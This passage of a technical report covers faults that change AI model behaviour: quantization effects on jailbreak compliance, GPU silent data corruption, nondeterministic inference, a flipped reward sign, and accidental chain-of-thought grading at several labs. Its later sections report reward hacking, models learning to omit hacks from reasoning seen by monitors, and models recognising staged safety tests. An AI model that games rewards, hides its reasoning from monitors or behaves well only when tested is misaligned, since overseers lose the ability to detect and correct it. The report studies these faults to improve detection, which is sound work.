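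Kaya then tested shuffled or random errors as large as the real rounding errors, to see whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect. The rates moved in both directions, and the changes averaged close to zero. Halving the real errors still made Llama comply 5.8 points less often, though a check of its text probabilities would probably not have detected the change. Neither an 8-bit version nor Q4_K_M in either model showed a significant shift. The effect therefore seems to depend on the exact pattern of rounding, which would explain why the studies' results differ. In Kadadekar's tests, a GPTQ version of Llama-3.2-3B refused 21 points less often than the original, while Kaya's GPTQ version of the same model complied with jailbreaks 5 points less often. The two studies also used different prompts. Both used other language models as judges and tested only small models, so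 the percentages may not apply to large commercial ones.

These shifts are hard to classify because the rounding can work exactly as designed and still change what the model does. Under Avižienis and colleagues' broad definition, the decision to ship such a version could count as a fault.

The template also affects safety. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) tested ways of restoring a model's safety behaviour after an attack. The success of existing methods varied widely with the template, because they rely on the same one being used throughout. The paper's own method varied less but was still affected. The blogger ndurner reports in *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies* that security evaluations of gpt-oss-20b sometimes differed by 10 points or more between providers. A safety result applies to a particular combination of weights, precision, template and engine,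 so a host that changes any of them should repeat the test.

### Conformance tests and reference implementations

A conformance test checks whether a host runs a model as its developer specified. Willison argued for such tests in 2025, and OpenAI added one to its gpt-oss files. Moonshot AI found that many complaints about a later model, K2 Thinking, came from wrong settings for randomness, so its service now enforces the correct values. Moonshot's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes six tests for hosts. The first checks whether a host enforces the required settings, and the host must pass it before the others begin. A five-minute test of reading text in images catches gross errors in image handling. Long mathematics problems can expose faults in quantization or in the engine's memory that short answers would hide. The other three tests cover image inputs, tool calls and complete programming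 tasks.

The whole set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, which is practical for a new model or a major update but too slow for every small change. EvalScope, an open-source testing framework, has shorter versions. Its *K2-Vendor-Verifier* repeats the tool-call comparison, and its *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)* checks only the settings. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so that they can find problems before customers do.

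These tests need a trustworthy reference. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* gives the engine version, precision and launch settings for each reference so that others can reproduce it. It repeats each test between 3 and 25 times and counts a gap as significant only if it exceeds the uncertainty in both the host's score and the reference's. It dates its results because hosts keep changing their software. Wu and colleagues warn that a dishonest host could recognise a public test and send only those requests to a faithful copy of the model. But the faults in Kimi K2 and gpt-oss were honest mistakes, which these tests are well suited to catching. Liu and colleagues found that many engine bugs cause no crash, so a host that only checks whether its service is running will miss them.

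Developers could catch template faults with even less effort by publishing a few sample conversations with the exact token numbers they should produce. These numbers do not vary by chance as a model's answers do, so a host could compare them in seconds after every update. This check would have caught the truncated strings in Kimi K2, but it would not catch a faulty kernel or a badly rounded weight.

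## Hardware errors and answers that vary between identical runs

A host that uses the right template, tokenizer and precision can still return a wrong answer because one of its chips has miscalculated. It can also give different answers to the same question even when every chip works properly. Engineers often cannot tell these two problems apart at first, which makes both harder to investigate.

### Chips that miscalculate

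Silent data corruption is a hardware error that goes unreported and can get past a computer's usual safeguards. Error-correcting codes protect stored data by adding extra bits that reveal small changes and often let the machine undo them. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) point out in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* that these codes do not check arithmetic. If a damaged circuit multiplies 6 by 7 and gets 46, the program continues with the wrong result.

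The size of the error depends on which bit is wrong. Computers store 12 in floating-point form as 1.5 × 2³. An error in the last bit of the 1.5 barely changes the number. But one wrong bit in the exponent can turn 2³ into 2⁶⁷, and 12 becomes about 220 billion billion.

Large operators first measured the problem in ordinary processors. Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) describes a fault that made rows disappear from a database, and reports that such cases can take months to debug. Meta found corruption in about one in a thousand devices, according to VentureBeat's *How Meta detects and mitigates silent errors*. Google's *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) reports a few bad processor cores per several thousand machines.

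Meta (2025) still gives a rate of about one fault per thousand devices, now referring to AI accelerators, compared with one per million for random bit flips like those cosmic rays cause. Meta does not state the period it counted over, so the rate cannot be converted into errors per month.

### How often it happens in large training runs

Meta published unusually detailed counts of the interruptions it had while training Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs. Training was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, 419 of them unexpectedly, and hardware caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions, according to Krishnamoorthy and Zorian (2025) in *Addressing Hardware Failures and Silent Data Corruption in the AI Infrastructure Buildout*. Meta attributed only six of the unexpected interruptions (1.4%) to silent data corruption. Google estimated that silent data corruption occurred every week or two while it trained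 its Gemini models.

The newest rate comes from *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a ByteDance study that checked calculations during 35 million GPU-hours of real training runs. It found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, and only three of the incidents caused a visible failure.

| Training | GPU-hours | Corruptions | GPU-hours per corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, interruptions only | 20.7 million | 6 | 3.5 million |
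| ByteDance, all detected | 35 million | 18 | 1.9 million |
| ByteDance, visible failures only | 35 million | 3 | 11.7 million |

At ByteDance's overall rate, a run on 10,000 GPUs would have a corruption about every eight days, close to Google's estimate. Visible failures were rarer than in the Llama 3 run, but the companies used different hardware and screening, and three cases is a very small sample. The rate also fell as engineers removed bad GPUs, with 13 of the 18 incidents coming in the first half of the period.

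New hardware can introduce faults. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) lists silent data corruption among the problems Meta had to solve when it began training on AMD's MI350X chips. The training-failure rate has since fallen by more than half from its peak.

### Training a model on faulty machines

For *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Ma, Pei and colleagues obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests. They paired each one with a healthy machine and trained the same model on both, using software that made all healthy machines produce identical results. Any difference within a pair therefore came from the faulty hardware.

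They first compared the results of individual calculations inside the model. Wrong values were rare on most machines, but some differed from the correct value by a factor of more than 100. Next came the gradient, the list of adjustments that a training step calculates for the model's weights. After each step they copied the healthy machine's weights to the faulty one, so that errors could not build up. They then measured the worst error in any step j relative to the size of the correct gradient:

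r = max ‖g′ⱼ − gⱼ‖ / ‖gⱼ‖

Here g′ is the gradient from the faulty machine and g is the correct one. On the worst machine, r was 5.1%.

Finally, Ma and colleagues let the errors accumulate over 2,500 training steps with a model the size of the smallest Llama 3. The loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text, stayed nearly identical on all machines, but the weights drifted apart. The drift was similarly fast on most faulty machines, even though some made errors far more often than others. They infer that a small disturbance is enough to send training down a different path, and that the shape of the problem determines how quickly the paths separate.

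Hardware faults can change a model's weights without making it worse. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model on a reading test called CosmosQA, shuffling the training data differently changed 6.7% of its answers, and training on most of the faulty machines changed fewer. But on one faulty machine, the loss jumped near the end of training and accuracy fell from about 91% to zero. Two other machines had similar jumps earlier in training and recovered.

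These experiments ran the whole model on one faulty machine. A large training run averages gradients from many machines, so if one in a thousand has an error of 5.1%, the error in the average is only about 0.005%. Averaging does not remove very large errors. Altenbernd and colleagues deliberately flipped bits while training small models, and only flips in the exponent had a measurable effect on the loss. The worst were in the backward pass, which calculates the gradient. These raised the gradient's size from about 2 to anywhere from 100 to 10¹⁹. Averaging a gradient of 10¹⁹ with 999 normal ones would still give about 10¹⁶.

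Training software usually shrinks an oversized gradient to a fixed length. This limits the size of the update, but one corrupted value can still dominate its direction. Pei, Lausen and Karypis (2025), in *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, found that the harm from corrupted values depended heavily on how stable the training was. With ordinary settings, the worst of 12 faulty machines ended with a loss only 0.17% higher than a healthy one. When they made each update ten times larger, training collapsed on one machine and went clearly worse on several others. A model with wider layers produced "not a number", the marker for an undefined result, on a machine that had trained the default model without any error. Training still failed when they skipped the affected steps.

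Altenbernd and colleagues used much higher error rates than real clusters have, and flipped bits only approximate broken circuits. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), which simulates faults in a GPU's individual logic gates, found that single-bit flips were a minority of the bit-flip errors. The work on real faulty machines is therefore better evidence of typical damage, but it covers short runs on single machines.

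Hardware faults in production can look like software bugs. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes ten ByteDance training runs that started from the same saved model. The loss jumped in six of them, at different steps, and engineers eventually traced this to a defective GPU. In another case, a GPU miscounted some tokens, and the program later crashed in correct code. Zheng and colleagues say that engineers, who naturally suspect the software first, often spend days or weeks looking for a bug that does not exist.

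### Finding the faulty chip

The simplest defence is to screen chips by running a calculation with a known answer and checking the result. Meta's Fleetscanner does this during maintenance and covers all machines every 45 to 60 days. A second tool, Ripple, runs tests lasting from milliseconds to seconds alongside normal work and covers the fleet in days. A third, Hardware Sentinel, looks for suspicious patterns in software errors and needs no test time. Meta reports that Hardware Sentinel outperforms the testing methods by 41%, but when Zheng and colleagues applied the approach to ByteDance's GPUs, it found only 17.5% of the defective ones.

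Screening misses many faults because they appear only with certain calculations and certain numbers. Lei and colleagues repeated one matrix multiplication 920,000 times on a faulty GPU and estimated an error rate of about two in a billion. The manufacturer's diagnostics, which take hours, detected two of the eight faulty machines in the study. All eight had passed stress tests before entering service, so their faults were probably harder to detect than average. Zheng and colleagues found that standard hardware tools detected 30% of ByteDance's defective GPUs.

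Chips also wear out. Only 25% of the faults that Zheng and colleagues studied appeared in tests before deployment, and 40% appeared after around a year of use. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) notes that heavy training can expose weak hardware that passed the factory's tests. Restarting a machine does not always fix the fault, and one of ByteDance's GPUs passed every test after a restart but failed again a month later.

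Doing the same work twice and comparing the results catches errors in real work. Repeating everything would roughly double the computation, so engineers repeat only part of it. Google used spare machines to look for corruption while training Gemini. *TrainSDC* (2026) describes a system called SpareTrain that uses idle GPU time and calculations that training repeats anyway. Training software often discards intermediate results to save memory and calculates them again later. Lei and colleagues compare the two results, and this kind of check found 12 of their 18 incidents.

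A checksum tests a matrix product without repeating it. Suppose a chip has to multiply these two matrices:

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8]

The correct product is [19 22; 43 50], whose rows add up to 41 and 93. There is a shortcut to the same two sums. First add up the rows of B, which gives 11 and 15, then multiply A by those:

1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41

3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93

If the chip had calculated 54 instead of 50, the second row would add up to 97 instead of 93, revealing the error. For matrices with 4,000 rows and columns, the check needs about 1/2,000 as much arithmetic as computing the product.

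The difficulty is that training uses low-precision numbers, so rounding makes the two sums differ slightly even on a healthy chip. Ma and colleagues tried checksums on their faulty machines and got frequent alarms on only one of them. Lei and colleagues had more success by adding up the results before the chip rounded them to low precision. An error had to be roughly 10,000 times larger for checksums on the rounded results to detect it as reliably. Their whole system slowed training by about 1.6% on average with a simpler checksum that covered some matrix products only partly, and by about 2.4% with one that covered them all. In production they checked only a sample, which reduced the slowdown to 0.86%.

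Deterministic replay is the most thorough method. Engineers return to a saved version of the model, repeat the same steps with the same data on different machines and look for the first difference in the results. Zheng and colleagues compare results only where groups of machines exchange data, which slows the work by less than 4%. Checking after every small calculation would make the work almost eight times slower and can change the timing enough to hide the fault. Their tool has found 40 defective GPUs, and training can usually resume within an hour.

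Replay works only if healthy machines always produce exactly the same result, down to the last bit. By default they often do not.

### Why the order of addition matters

A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so it rounds after each addition. Imagine one that keeps three digits and has to add 1,000, −1,000 and 0.4:

(1,000 − 1,000) + 0.4 = 0.4

1,000 + (−1,000 + 0.4) = 1,000 − 1,000 = 0

In the second line, −999.6 rounds to −1,000 and the 0.4 disappears. Both calculations follow the rules correctly, and no part is broken. If the order of operations can change from one run to the next, this is numerical nondeterminism.

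Other people's requests can change the order in which the numbers are added. An inference engine processes many requests together in a batch to use the GPU more efficiently. If the batch is large, every part of the chip has work, and one part can add all three numbers from left to right. If the batch is small, some parts would be idle, so the software may split the sum. One part takes the 1,000, another adds −1,000 and 0.4, and the software combines the two results. The answer is 0.4 with the large batch and 0 with the small one. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) shows real GPU code in which the batch size determines how many pieces the sum is split into.

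This can change an answer even at temperature zero, where the engine always picks the token with the highest score instead of drawing one at random. Suppose a user asks whether a museum is open, and the sum above is the score for "Yes", while "No" scores 0.2. The busy server answers "Yes" and the quiet one answers "No". Real rounding errors are far smaller, so they matter only when two tokens are almost tied for the highest score. But a long answer contains many choices, and one different token can change the rest of the answer.

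Repeating a request in an identical batch would normally give the same answer, so *God Does Not Play Dice* separates this batch effect from true run-to-run variation, in which parts of the chip add their results in whatever order they finish. Such variation is now uncommon in language model inference. Batches can also affect answers in other ways. Some models send each token to a few specialised parts called experts, which have limited capacity, so one user's tokens can affect where another's go, as *DiFR* (2025) explains. *Vosti* (2026) adds that the engine's scheduling and its store of earlier calculations can also change results.

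### The price of identical answers

In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab identified batch size as a main reason why language models give varying answers at temperature zero. Its remedy was batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order however many requests are processed together. vLLM and SGLang have adopted this approach. *DiFR* notes that the approach gives identical results only if the model, software and type of chip all stay the same, so two hosts with different hardware could still produce different results.

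A fixed order is slower because the software can no longer choose the fastest way to split the work. *LLM-42* (2026) tested a batch of 11 requests in which only one needed a reproducible answer. The engine had to use the slower kernels for all 11, and total output fell by 56%, to about 415 tokens per second. This is a single test and probably close to a worst case, since ten of the requests didn't need the slower kernels. But it helps explain why companies mostly use this mode for debugging.

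*CoRun* (2026) proposes a faster solution. Most of the standard kernels it examines give a token the same result at any position in a batch, as long as the batch keeps the same shape. The system therefore controls how it groups requests and pads the gaps, so it can keep using fast kernels.

Reproducibility seems to add much less overhead in training than in serving. ByteDance uses a fixed order for calculations and for messages between machines in all its production training. Zheng and colleagues measured a difference of less than 0.01% in the time per step, and debugging time fell by 70%. One likely reason is that engineers choose the batch size in training, while a public service has to take requests as they come.

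*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against deterministic inference altogether and treats variety in a model's answers as valuable. This is a reasonable objection to giving every user the same answer, but engineers can keep that variety and still make runs repeatable. ByteDance, for example, shuffles its training data at random and records the random choices so that it can repeat them.

### How variation gets in the way of an investigation

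Varying answers can hide a regression, a change that makes the system worse. Suppose engineers ask a model 1,000 questions at temperature zero before and after an update that should not affect its output. If the engine is deterministic, a single changed answer is a reason to look for a bug. But if 30 answers usually change between identical runs, engineers could easily miss a bug that changes another five.

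Zheng and colleagues found the same difficulty in training. They ran the same training job on 64 GPUs including a defective one, on 64 healthy GPUs, and on 128 healthy GPUs. Changing the number of GPUs affected the loss more than the defect did. An engineer who tried to reproduce a suspicious result on a smaller, cheaper cluster therefore could not have told from the loss whether a chip was at fault.

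Users' complaints are hard to reproduce for similar reasons. An engineer who sends the same prompt to the same model may get a good answer because the original request was batched with others that nobody recorded, or because it went to a machine with a faulty GPU. If the engine were deterministic, the engineer could repeat the request on several machines and suspect any that gave a different answer. *DiFR* points out that customers could check a hosting company in the same way, by running the model themselves and looking for an exact match.

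Reinforcement learning has a further problem. The model's answers usually come from a fast inference engine, and separate training software then recalculates how probable each token was. Before any update, both programs use the same weights, so this ratio should be exactly 1:

ratio = probability in training / probability in the engine

The ratio for a whole answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the training software's figure is 0.1% too high for each of 1,000 tokens, the product is 1.001¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2.7, and training treats the answer as though a noticeably different model had written it. If the errors are random, they mostly cancel and leave a discrepancy of around 3%. Small differences are therefore often tolerable, but a consistent one can distort what the model learns, even though both programs work as designed.

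### Harm beyond lost computing time

The clearest damage from silent data corruption occurred outside AI. Meta's missing database rows are one example. Another is a Google processor core that encrypted data incorrectly, so that only the same core could decrypt it. Slashdot's *How Reliable Are Modern CPUs?* likens this to an accidental ransomware attack. A rare arithmetic error can destroy information, and an AI company's databases are as exposed as anyone else's.

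The documented effects of hardware errors on AI models are mostly interrupted training, discarded checkpoints and lost engineering time. The fine-tuned model that fell to zero accuracy was part of an experiment, and any ordinary test would have caught the failure before release. A subtler fault could leave a released model slightly worse without anyone knowing, but the small effects seen in stable training suggest that this is usually minor.

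There is less evidence about faults in the chips that run models for users. Meta warns that a persistent fault could affect thousands of users and bypass privacy or integrity rules, but gives no example. @Scale's summary of a talk by the chipmaker Nvidia, *Silent Errors in Large Scale LLM Training*, calls the effects on large-scale training and inference "poorly understood". Such errors are easy to mistake for the model's own, so a lack of known cases is only weak reassurance.

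There is even less evidence that numerical nondeterminism causes harm directly. Rounding differences normally change which token is chosen only when the model rates the leading options almost equally. If they change an assistant's answer from safe to dangerous, the model was already close to giving the dangerous answer, and the underlying failure is in its learned behaviour. Indirect harm is more plausible, because a company that cannot reproduce a dangerous answer may dismiss the report or leave the real fault unfixed.

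## Bugs in training code that change what a model learns

A bug in the code that calculates the reward can push the model in the same wrong direction at every step, so that training successfully moves the model toward the wrong goal. Errors from a faulty chip, by contrast, are scattered, and much of the damage averages out over a long training run.

### A flipped sign at OpenAI

In 2019 OpenAI was using human preferences to tune GPT-2, an early language model. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, describe a task in which GPT-2 continued a short passage from a book and the continuation was supposed to be cheerful. Nobody can write a formula for cheerfulness, so they trained the model in four steps:

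1. GPT-2 wrote four continuations of each passage.
2. Paid labellers picked the most positive and happy one.
3. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict these choices. It gives each continuation a score r, which is higher if people are more likely to choose it.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusted GPT-2 so that its continuations scored higher.

The last step can go wrong even without a bug, because the reward model is only reliable for text similar to what it was trained on. In a related experiment without any safeguard, GPT-2 wrote "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

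R = r − β log(π / ρ)

Here π is the probability the tuned model gives a continuation, ρ is the probability the original GPT-2 gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If tuning has made a continuation ten times more likely, the logarithm is about 2.3. The original model would almost never have written gibberish, so for gibberish ρ is tiny and the penalty is large.

The table shows what happens to three continuations when signs change. The scores and penalties are invented.

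| | Cheerful | Offensive | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score r | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Drift penalty | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Intended reward (r − penalty) | 1.5 | −2.5 | −4 |
| Only r flipped (−r − penalty) | −2.5 | 1.5 | −4 |
| Only the penalty flipped (r + penalty) | 2.5 | −1.5 | 4 |
| Both flipped (−r + penalty) | −1.5 | 2.5 | 4 |

While tidying up their code, the researchers introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. The model soon wrote only fluent, sexually explicit text, however innocent the passage. Labellers had been told to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive content as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful, so the reward model gave such text very low scores. The flipped sign turned these into very high rewards.

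The formula predicts fluent, offensive text if only r is flipped. Ziegler and colleagues instead write that flipping the reward would usually produce incoherent text, and that it did not do so here because the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. If "the reward" means r, this is backwards, since flipping both signs would favour gibberish. The explanation works only if "the reward" means the whole of R, because flipping R reverses both r and the penalty, and flipping the penalty a second time restores its correct sign. That is probably what happened, because it is the only reading that fits the reported result, but the paper does not show the faulty code.

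Signs are easy to get wrong in this kind of work because training increases a reward but decreases a loss. The paper's formula for training the reward model is missing a minus sign. Code that followed it literally would train the reward model to give low scores to the continuations people had chosen. The working code must have had the correct sign, since labellers preferred the properly tuned model's continuations to the original's 88% of the time.

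The researchers were asleep during the faulty run and noticed the problem only after training had finished. They suggest letting any labeller stop a training run, much as Toyota's Andon cord lets factory workers halt the production line. This would help only if labellers were reading the model's output during training, as they did in some of the paper's experiments, where the reward model was regularly retrained on their latest choices. With the sign flipped, this feedback could not have corrected the model, because the more consistently labellers rejected explicit text, the more training would have rewarded it.

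An automatic alarm would also have needed to monitor the average r, which should have fallen steeply during the faulty run while the flipped reward rose. Engineers who looked only at the flipped reward would have thought the run was succeeding.

The bug was obvious once somebody read the output. The same paper describes a less obvious failure that involved no bug. The researchers also trained GPT-2 to summarise news articles, and it learned to copy whole sentences 98% of the time. Labellers liked these summaries, possibly because copied sentences are quick to check for accuracy. The researchers failed to catch the copying while collecting the labels because the output looked reasonable, and a bug can go unnoticed for the same reason.

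### Why developers avoid grading reasoning

Many newer models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can use this text to catch reward hacking, the shortcuts that models often learn during reinforcement learning. For example, a model that has to make a program pass a test might change the test instead of fixing the program. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, reports that agents found more complex and less visible hacks as the company scaled up reinforcement learning. A monitor that could read the agents' reasoning caught many more hacks than one that saw only their actions and answers.

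Monitoring a model's reasoning for cheating works only as long as the model has no incentive to hide anything there. Suppose a model cheats on 20 out of 100 tasks and its reasoning mentions the cheating each time. If the grading software has access to the reasoning and deducts points for these mentions, the model can avoid the penalty by solving the tasks honestly, which may be difficult, or by cheating without mentioning it. If it learns to leave out the mentions, it still cheats on 20 tasks, but a monitor that relies on them finds none.

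Developers try to keep the chain of thought away from the grader, so that the reward depends only on the model's actions and answers. If the program that prepares a transcript for grading fails to remove the reasoning, the grader may take it into account. This would be a conventional software fault, but its effects would end up in the model's weights. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all disclosed that they had accidentally graded some reasoning.

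### How reasoning reached the graders

The largest known exposure was at Anthropic, where a technical error gave the reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of training episodes (attempts at a task) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave only to selected partners. The safety research organisation Redwood Research criticised the company in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, which reports that the same error affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. A reader's comment below the post quotes Anthropic as saying that the error affected only office tasks, the operation of a computer's graphical interface, and a small set of science and technology problems.

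Anthropic had already disclosed a separate error in the system card for Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety. That error exposed less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic apparently did not yet know that the other error affected about 800 times as much of the model's training.

Graders had also seen the reasoning of an older model, Claude Opus 4, but Redwood Research attributes this to miscommunication. Anthropic seems not to have clearly decided whether to avoid grading reasoning, so the software may have done what its programmers intended.

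Redwood Research suggests, in what it calls wild speculation, that Anthropic's 8% error may have arisen because many teams were building training tasks in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking all of them.

At OpenAI, the graders were language models that read a transcript and scored it. Some of them could see the chain of thought during the training of several recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's analysis of the problem. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts. OpenAI found the problem when it built a system that automatically detects graded reasoning and ran it on past training runs.

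*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's reasoning as well. The run was small and not part of any production model, and Google analysed it to estimate the effect of such a penalty. Other runs may also have been affected.

These bugs can also affect later models, because companies sometimes train new models on the output of older ones. A model that learned to leave things out of its reasoning could pass that behavior on. Redwood Research worries that developers will find it hard to detect such inherited problems afterwards.

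### Concealment at Google

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the results of the Google run. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end.

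For every 100 hacks at the start, 11 were silent and 89 were open. If the 26% increase in signs of hacking means there were 126 hacks at the end, about 46 were silent and 80 were open. Silent hacks roughly quadrupled, while open ones fell by only about 10%. Hacking-related words fell much more, which suggests that the model still admitted most of its hacks but used fewer or vaguer words for them. A monitor that searches for suspicious words would have lost more of its ability to detect hacks than one that reads the reasoning carefully.

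Google also looked at a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. The frequency of hacking-related words stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused their decline in the first. It is less clear that the penalty caused the 26% increase in hacking, because models often discover more shortcuts as reinforcement learning continues. This was also one small run, so the same penalty could have a larger or smaller effect on a production model.

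### No clear damage at OpenAI

OpenAI concluded that its accident probably had no substantial effect on how well people can monitor its models. The company offered three kinds of evidence, which Redwood Research reviewed:

- Graders that could see the reasoning gave much the same scores as graders that could not.
- A measure of how much a monitor can learn from a model's reasoning stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training. For GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI also repeated the training and found no effect on this measure. It did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.
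- In separate experiments, OpenAI deliberately rewarded certain features of the reasoning, such as sounding more confident. Various amounts of training were not enough to change these features much. All but one of the experiments used more affected samples than any of the released models had.

Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI. It estimates that the evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the affected models. The evidence makes a large, general effect unlikely, but these tests could have missed a narrow one.

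For example, suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a goal of seeking power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader gave it a worse score only in those cases. The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal without otherwise changing its reasoning, so the general measure would stay the same. Comparing the graders' scores might not reveal the problem either. Two graders that cannot see the reasoning could plausibly disagree 3% of the time just because their instructions differ slightly, and an effect on 0.1% of scores would be too small to distinguish from that disagreement.

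In this example, the penalty would apply to only 0.1% × 1.5% = 0.0015% of all attempts, or 15 in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, which seems to be an error.) But if the training run involved ten trillion tokens, which is a guess in the review, 0.0015% would still be 150 million tokens. Redwood Research says this could exceed the amount of training in almost all research on how quickly such pressure changes a model's reasoning. OpenAI treats the true size of the run as commercially sensitive.

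Redwood Research estimates a chance of about 3% that the accident taught the models to hide power-seeking goals or something similarly worrying. Even then, it expects their reasoning would usually still reveal an attempt to do damage. Developers would mainly lose early evidence that a model has bad goals, before it acts on them.

Redwood Research's review supports OpenAI's conclusion fairly strongly, because Redwood had early access to the analysis and OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions. But some claims still depend on evidence OpenAI has not published. Redwood says the analysis would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively.

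### Why the results differ

The difference is probably due in large part to what was graded. In Google's run, the penalty targeted shortcuts, and the model described them in its reasoning, so it could directly raise its reward by leaving the description out. OpenAI's graders could see the reasoning, but it had little measurable effect on their scores, so the model probably had little to gain by changing it.

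The same distinction applies to Anthropic's 8% figure, which measures how often the reward code received the model's reasoning, not how often the reasoning changed the reward. In an office task, a grader might only check whether a spreadsheet contains the right total, so the reasoning would have no effect. But if the grader is a language model that also judges conduct, it could easily lower the score for a stated plan to cheat.

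The amount of training matters too. Redwood Research assumes, for lack of better evidence, that weak pressure over many attempts has about the same effect as strong pressure over proportionally fewer:

equivalent attempts = all attempts × share exposed × strength of the effect

If a grader sees the reasoning in 1.5% of a run's 10 million attempts, and the reasoning has 1% of its maximum possible influence on the reward in those attempts, the total pressure on the reasoning is equivalent to 1,500 attempts at maximum influence. A run of only 2,000 attempts, all at maximum influence, would put slightly more pressure on the reasoning. A fault that affects a small percentage of a large run can therefore matter about as much as one that affects all of a small run.

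The companies also used different measures. Google counted hacks that the model did not mention, which is the behaviour its penalty would encourage, while OpenAI used a more general measure that could miss a change in one rare kind of statement. A fairer comparison would apply Google's count to OpenAI's models, or train the same model twice with the same number of exposed attempts and change only what the grader penalises. For now, the results are compatible. Google's run is good evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning can cause concealment. OpenAI's analysis is moderately good evidence that brief exposure to a grader whose scores mostly don't depend on the reasoning does not cause much concealment.

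A model's reasoning can also become less informative without any bug in the training code. Training that rewards only final answers can change how a model reasons, because habits it learns in its answers carry over to its reasoning. One of the critics at Redwood Research guesses that the reasoning of Anthropic's models reveals considerably less than that of OpenAI's models, but doubts that the accidental grading is the main reason. He suspects that Anthropic's models do not distinguish strongly between their reasoning and their answers, so rewarding certain answers also changes the reasoning. If he is right, fixing every such bug would solve only part of the problem.

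### Repeated errors and the case for better checks

Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have changed its development process after the first error in Opus 4.6, at least enough to keep reasoning away from graders. It estimates that someone could have noticed the 8% error in a few hours, and that a fairly reliable process for catching such faults before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build. These are outsiders' guesses, but some simple arithmetic supports the claim that the large error was easy to find. If an engineer inspects n randomly chosen inputs to the grader and a share s of them contain reasoning, the chance of seeing at least one is

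1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

An engineer who inspects 100 inputs has a 99.98% chance of seeing at least one affected by an error that occurs in 8% of inputs. If the error occurs in 0.01%, the chance is only about 1%, and the engineer would need to inspect roughly 30,000 inputs to raise it to 95%. Manual checks are good enough to catch faults like Anthropic's larger one but not its smaller one. The engineer also has to know that the reasoning should not be in the inputs, which may not have been clear at Anthropic, and the sample has to cover every type of task. If it had included only programming tasks, it would probably have missed the 8% error.

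Automatic scans can cover far more data. The simplest kind searches the grader's input for text from the model's reasoning. Redwood Research suggests another, which changes only the reasoning in a finished attempt and regrades it. If the score changes by more than it normally varies, the reasoning is affecting the reward.

A text search shows whether the grader receives the reasoning, even if it almost never uses it, but would miss reasoning that reached the grader in another form, such as a summary. Changing the reasoning shows whether it affects the score, but can miss a weak or rare effect. The effect in OpenAI's graders would have been hard to detect this way, because it was too small to distinguish from the effect of slightly different instructions. Using both methods seems sensible, since neither requires new theory about how models learn.

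Redwood Research qualifies its criticism. It praises Anthropic for disclosing the errors and says they do not represent the general quality of the company's safety work. Anthropic did not rely much on the chain of thought when it argued that its models were safe, so protecting it was not a top priority. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview also uses other evidence, including tests of the model's behaviour and analysis of its internal calculations. It rates the overall risk from misaligned models as "very low, but higher than for previous models".

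The same post praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training. OpenAI later found that it had made a similar mistake, although some of its staff had reportedly worked hard to prevent it. This makes Anthropic look less unusual. It also suggests that careful, well-meaning staff are not enough to prevent such errors, and that a company with no known error may not have looked for one. The criticism of Anthropic still seems fair, because a second, much larger error remained after the company had found the first.

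Redwood Research is more worried about what similar mistakes could do to other safety tests. Developers sometimes stage situations in which a model could misbehave, apparently without being caught. If these situations, or ones very like them, end up in the training data, the model may learn to recognise them and behave well only in them. The test results would then improve without the model becoming any safer. Redwood Research thinks current models are probably not capable enough for such an error to be catastrophic, but it expects the consequences to become more serious as companies rely on these tests to decide whether a more dangerous model is safe to use. It also expects such mistakes to become more common as AI systems take over more of the development work, because those systems mainly optimise for what their developers might check.

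## Faults in the prompts, memory and retrieval around deployed assistants

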